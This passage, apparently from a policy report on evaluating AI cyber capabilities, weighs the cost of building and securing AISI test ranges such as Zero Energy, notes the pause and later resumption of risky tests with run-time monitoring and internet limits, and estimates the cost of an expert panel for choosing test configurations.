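Building the test environment is likely to take more work than running it. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Simulated employees and defenders would add to the work. Making the tests safe also takes time. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access.

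The panel would be cheap by comparison. For the five-descriptor grid, ten experts would each need a little over two hours to rate the 67 pairs at two minutes a pair, and seven and a half hours to judge the 90 remaining configurations at five minutes each. At $100 an hour, the panel would cost just under $10,000. It would probably pay for itself if the experts' choices saved AISI from building one unhelpful range. Testers should still choose a few tests at random from the configurations the panel considered safe, because only those tests can reveal a hazard the panel overlooked.
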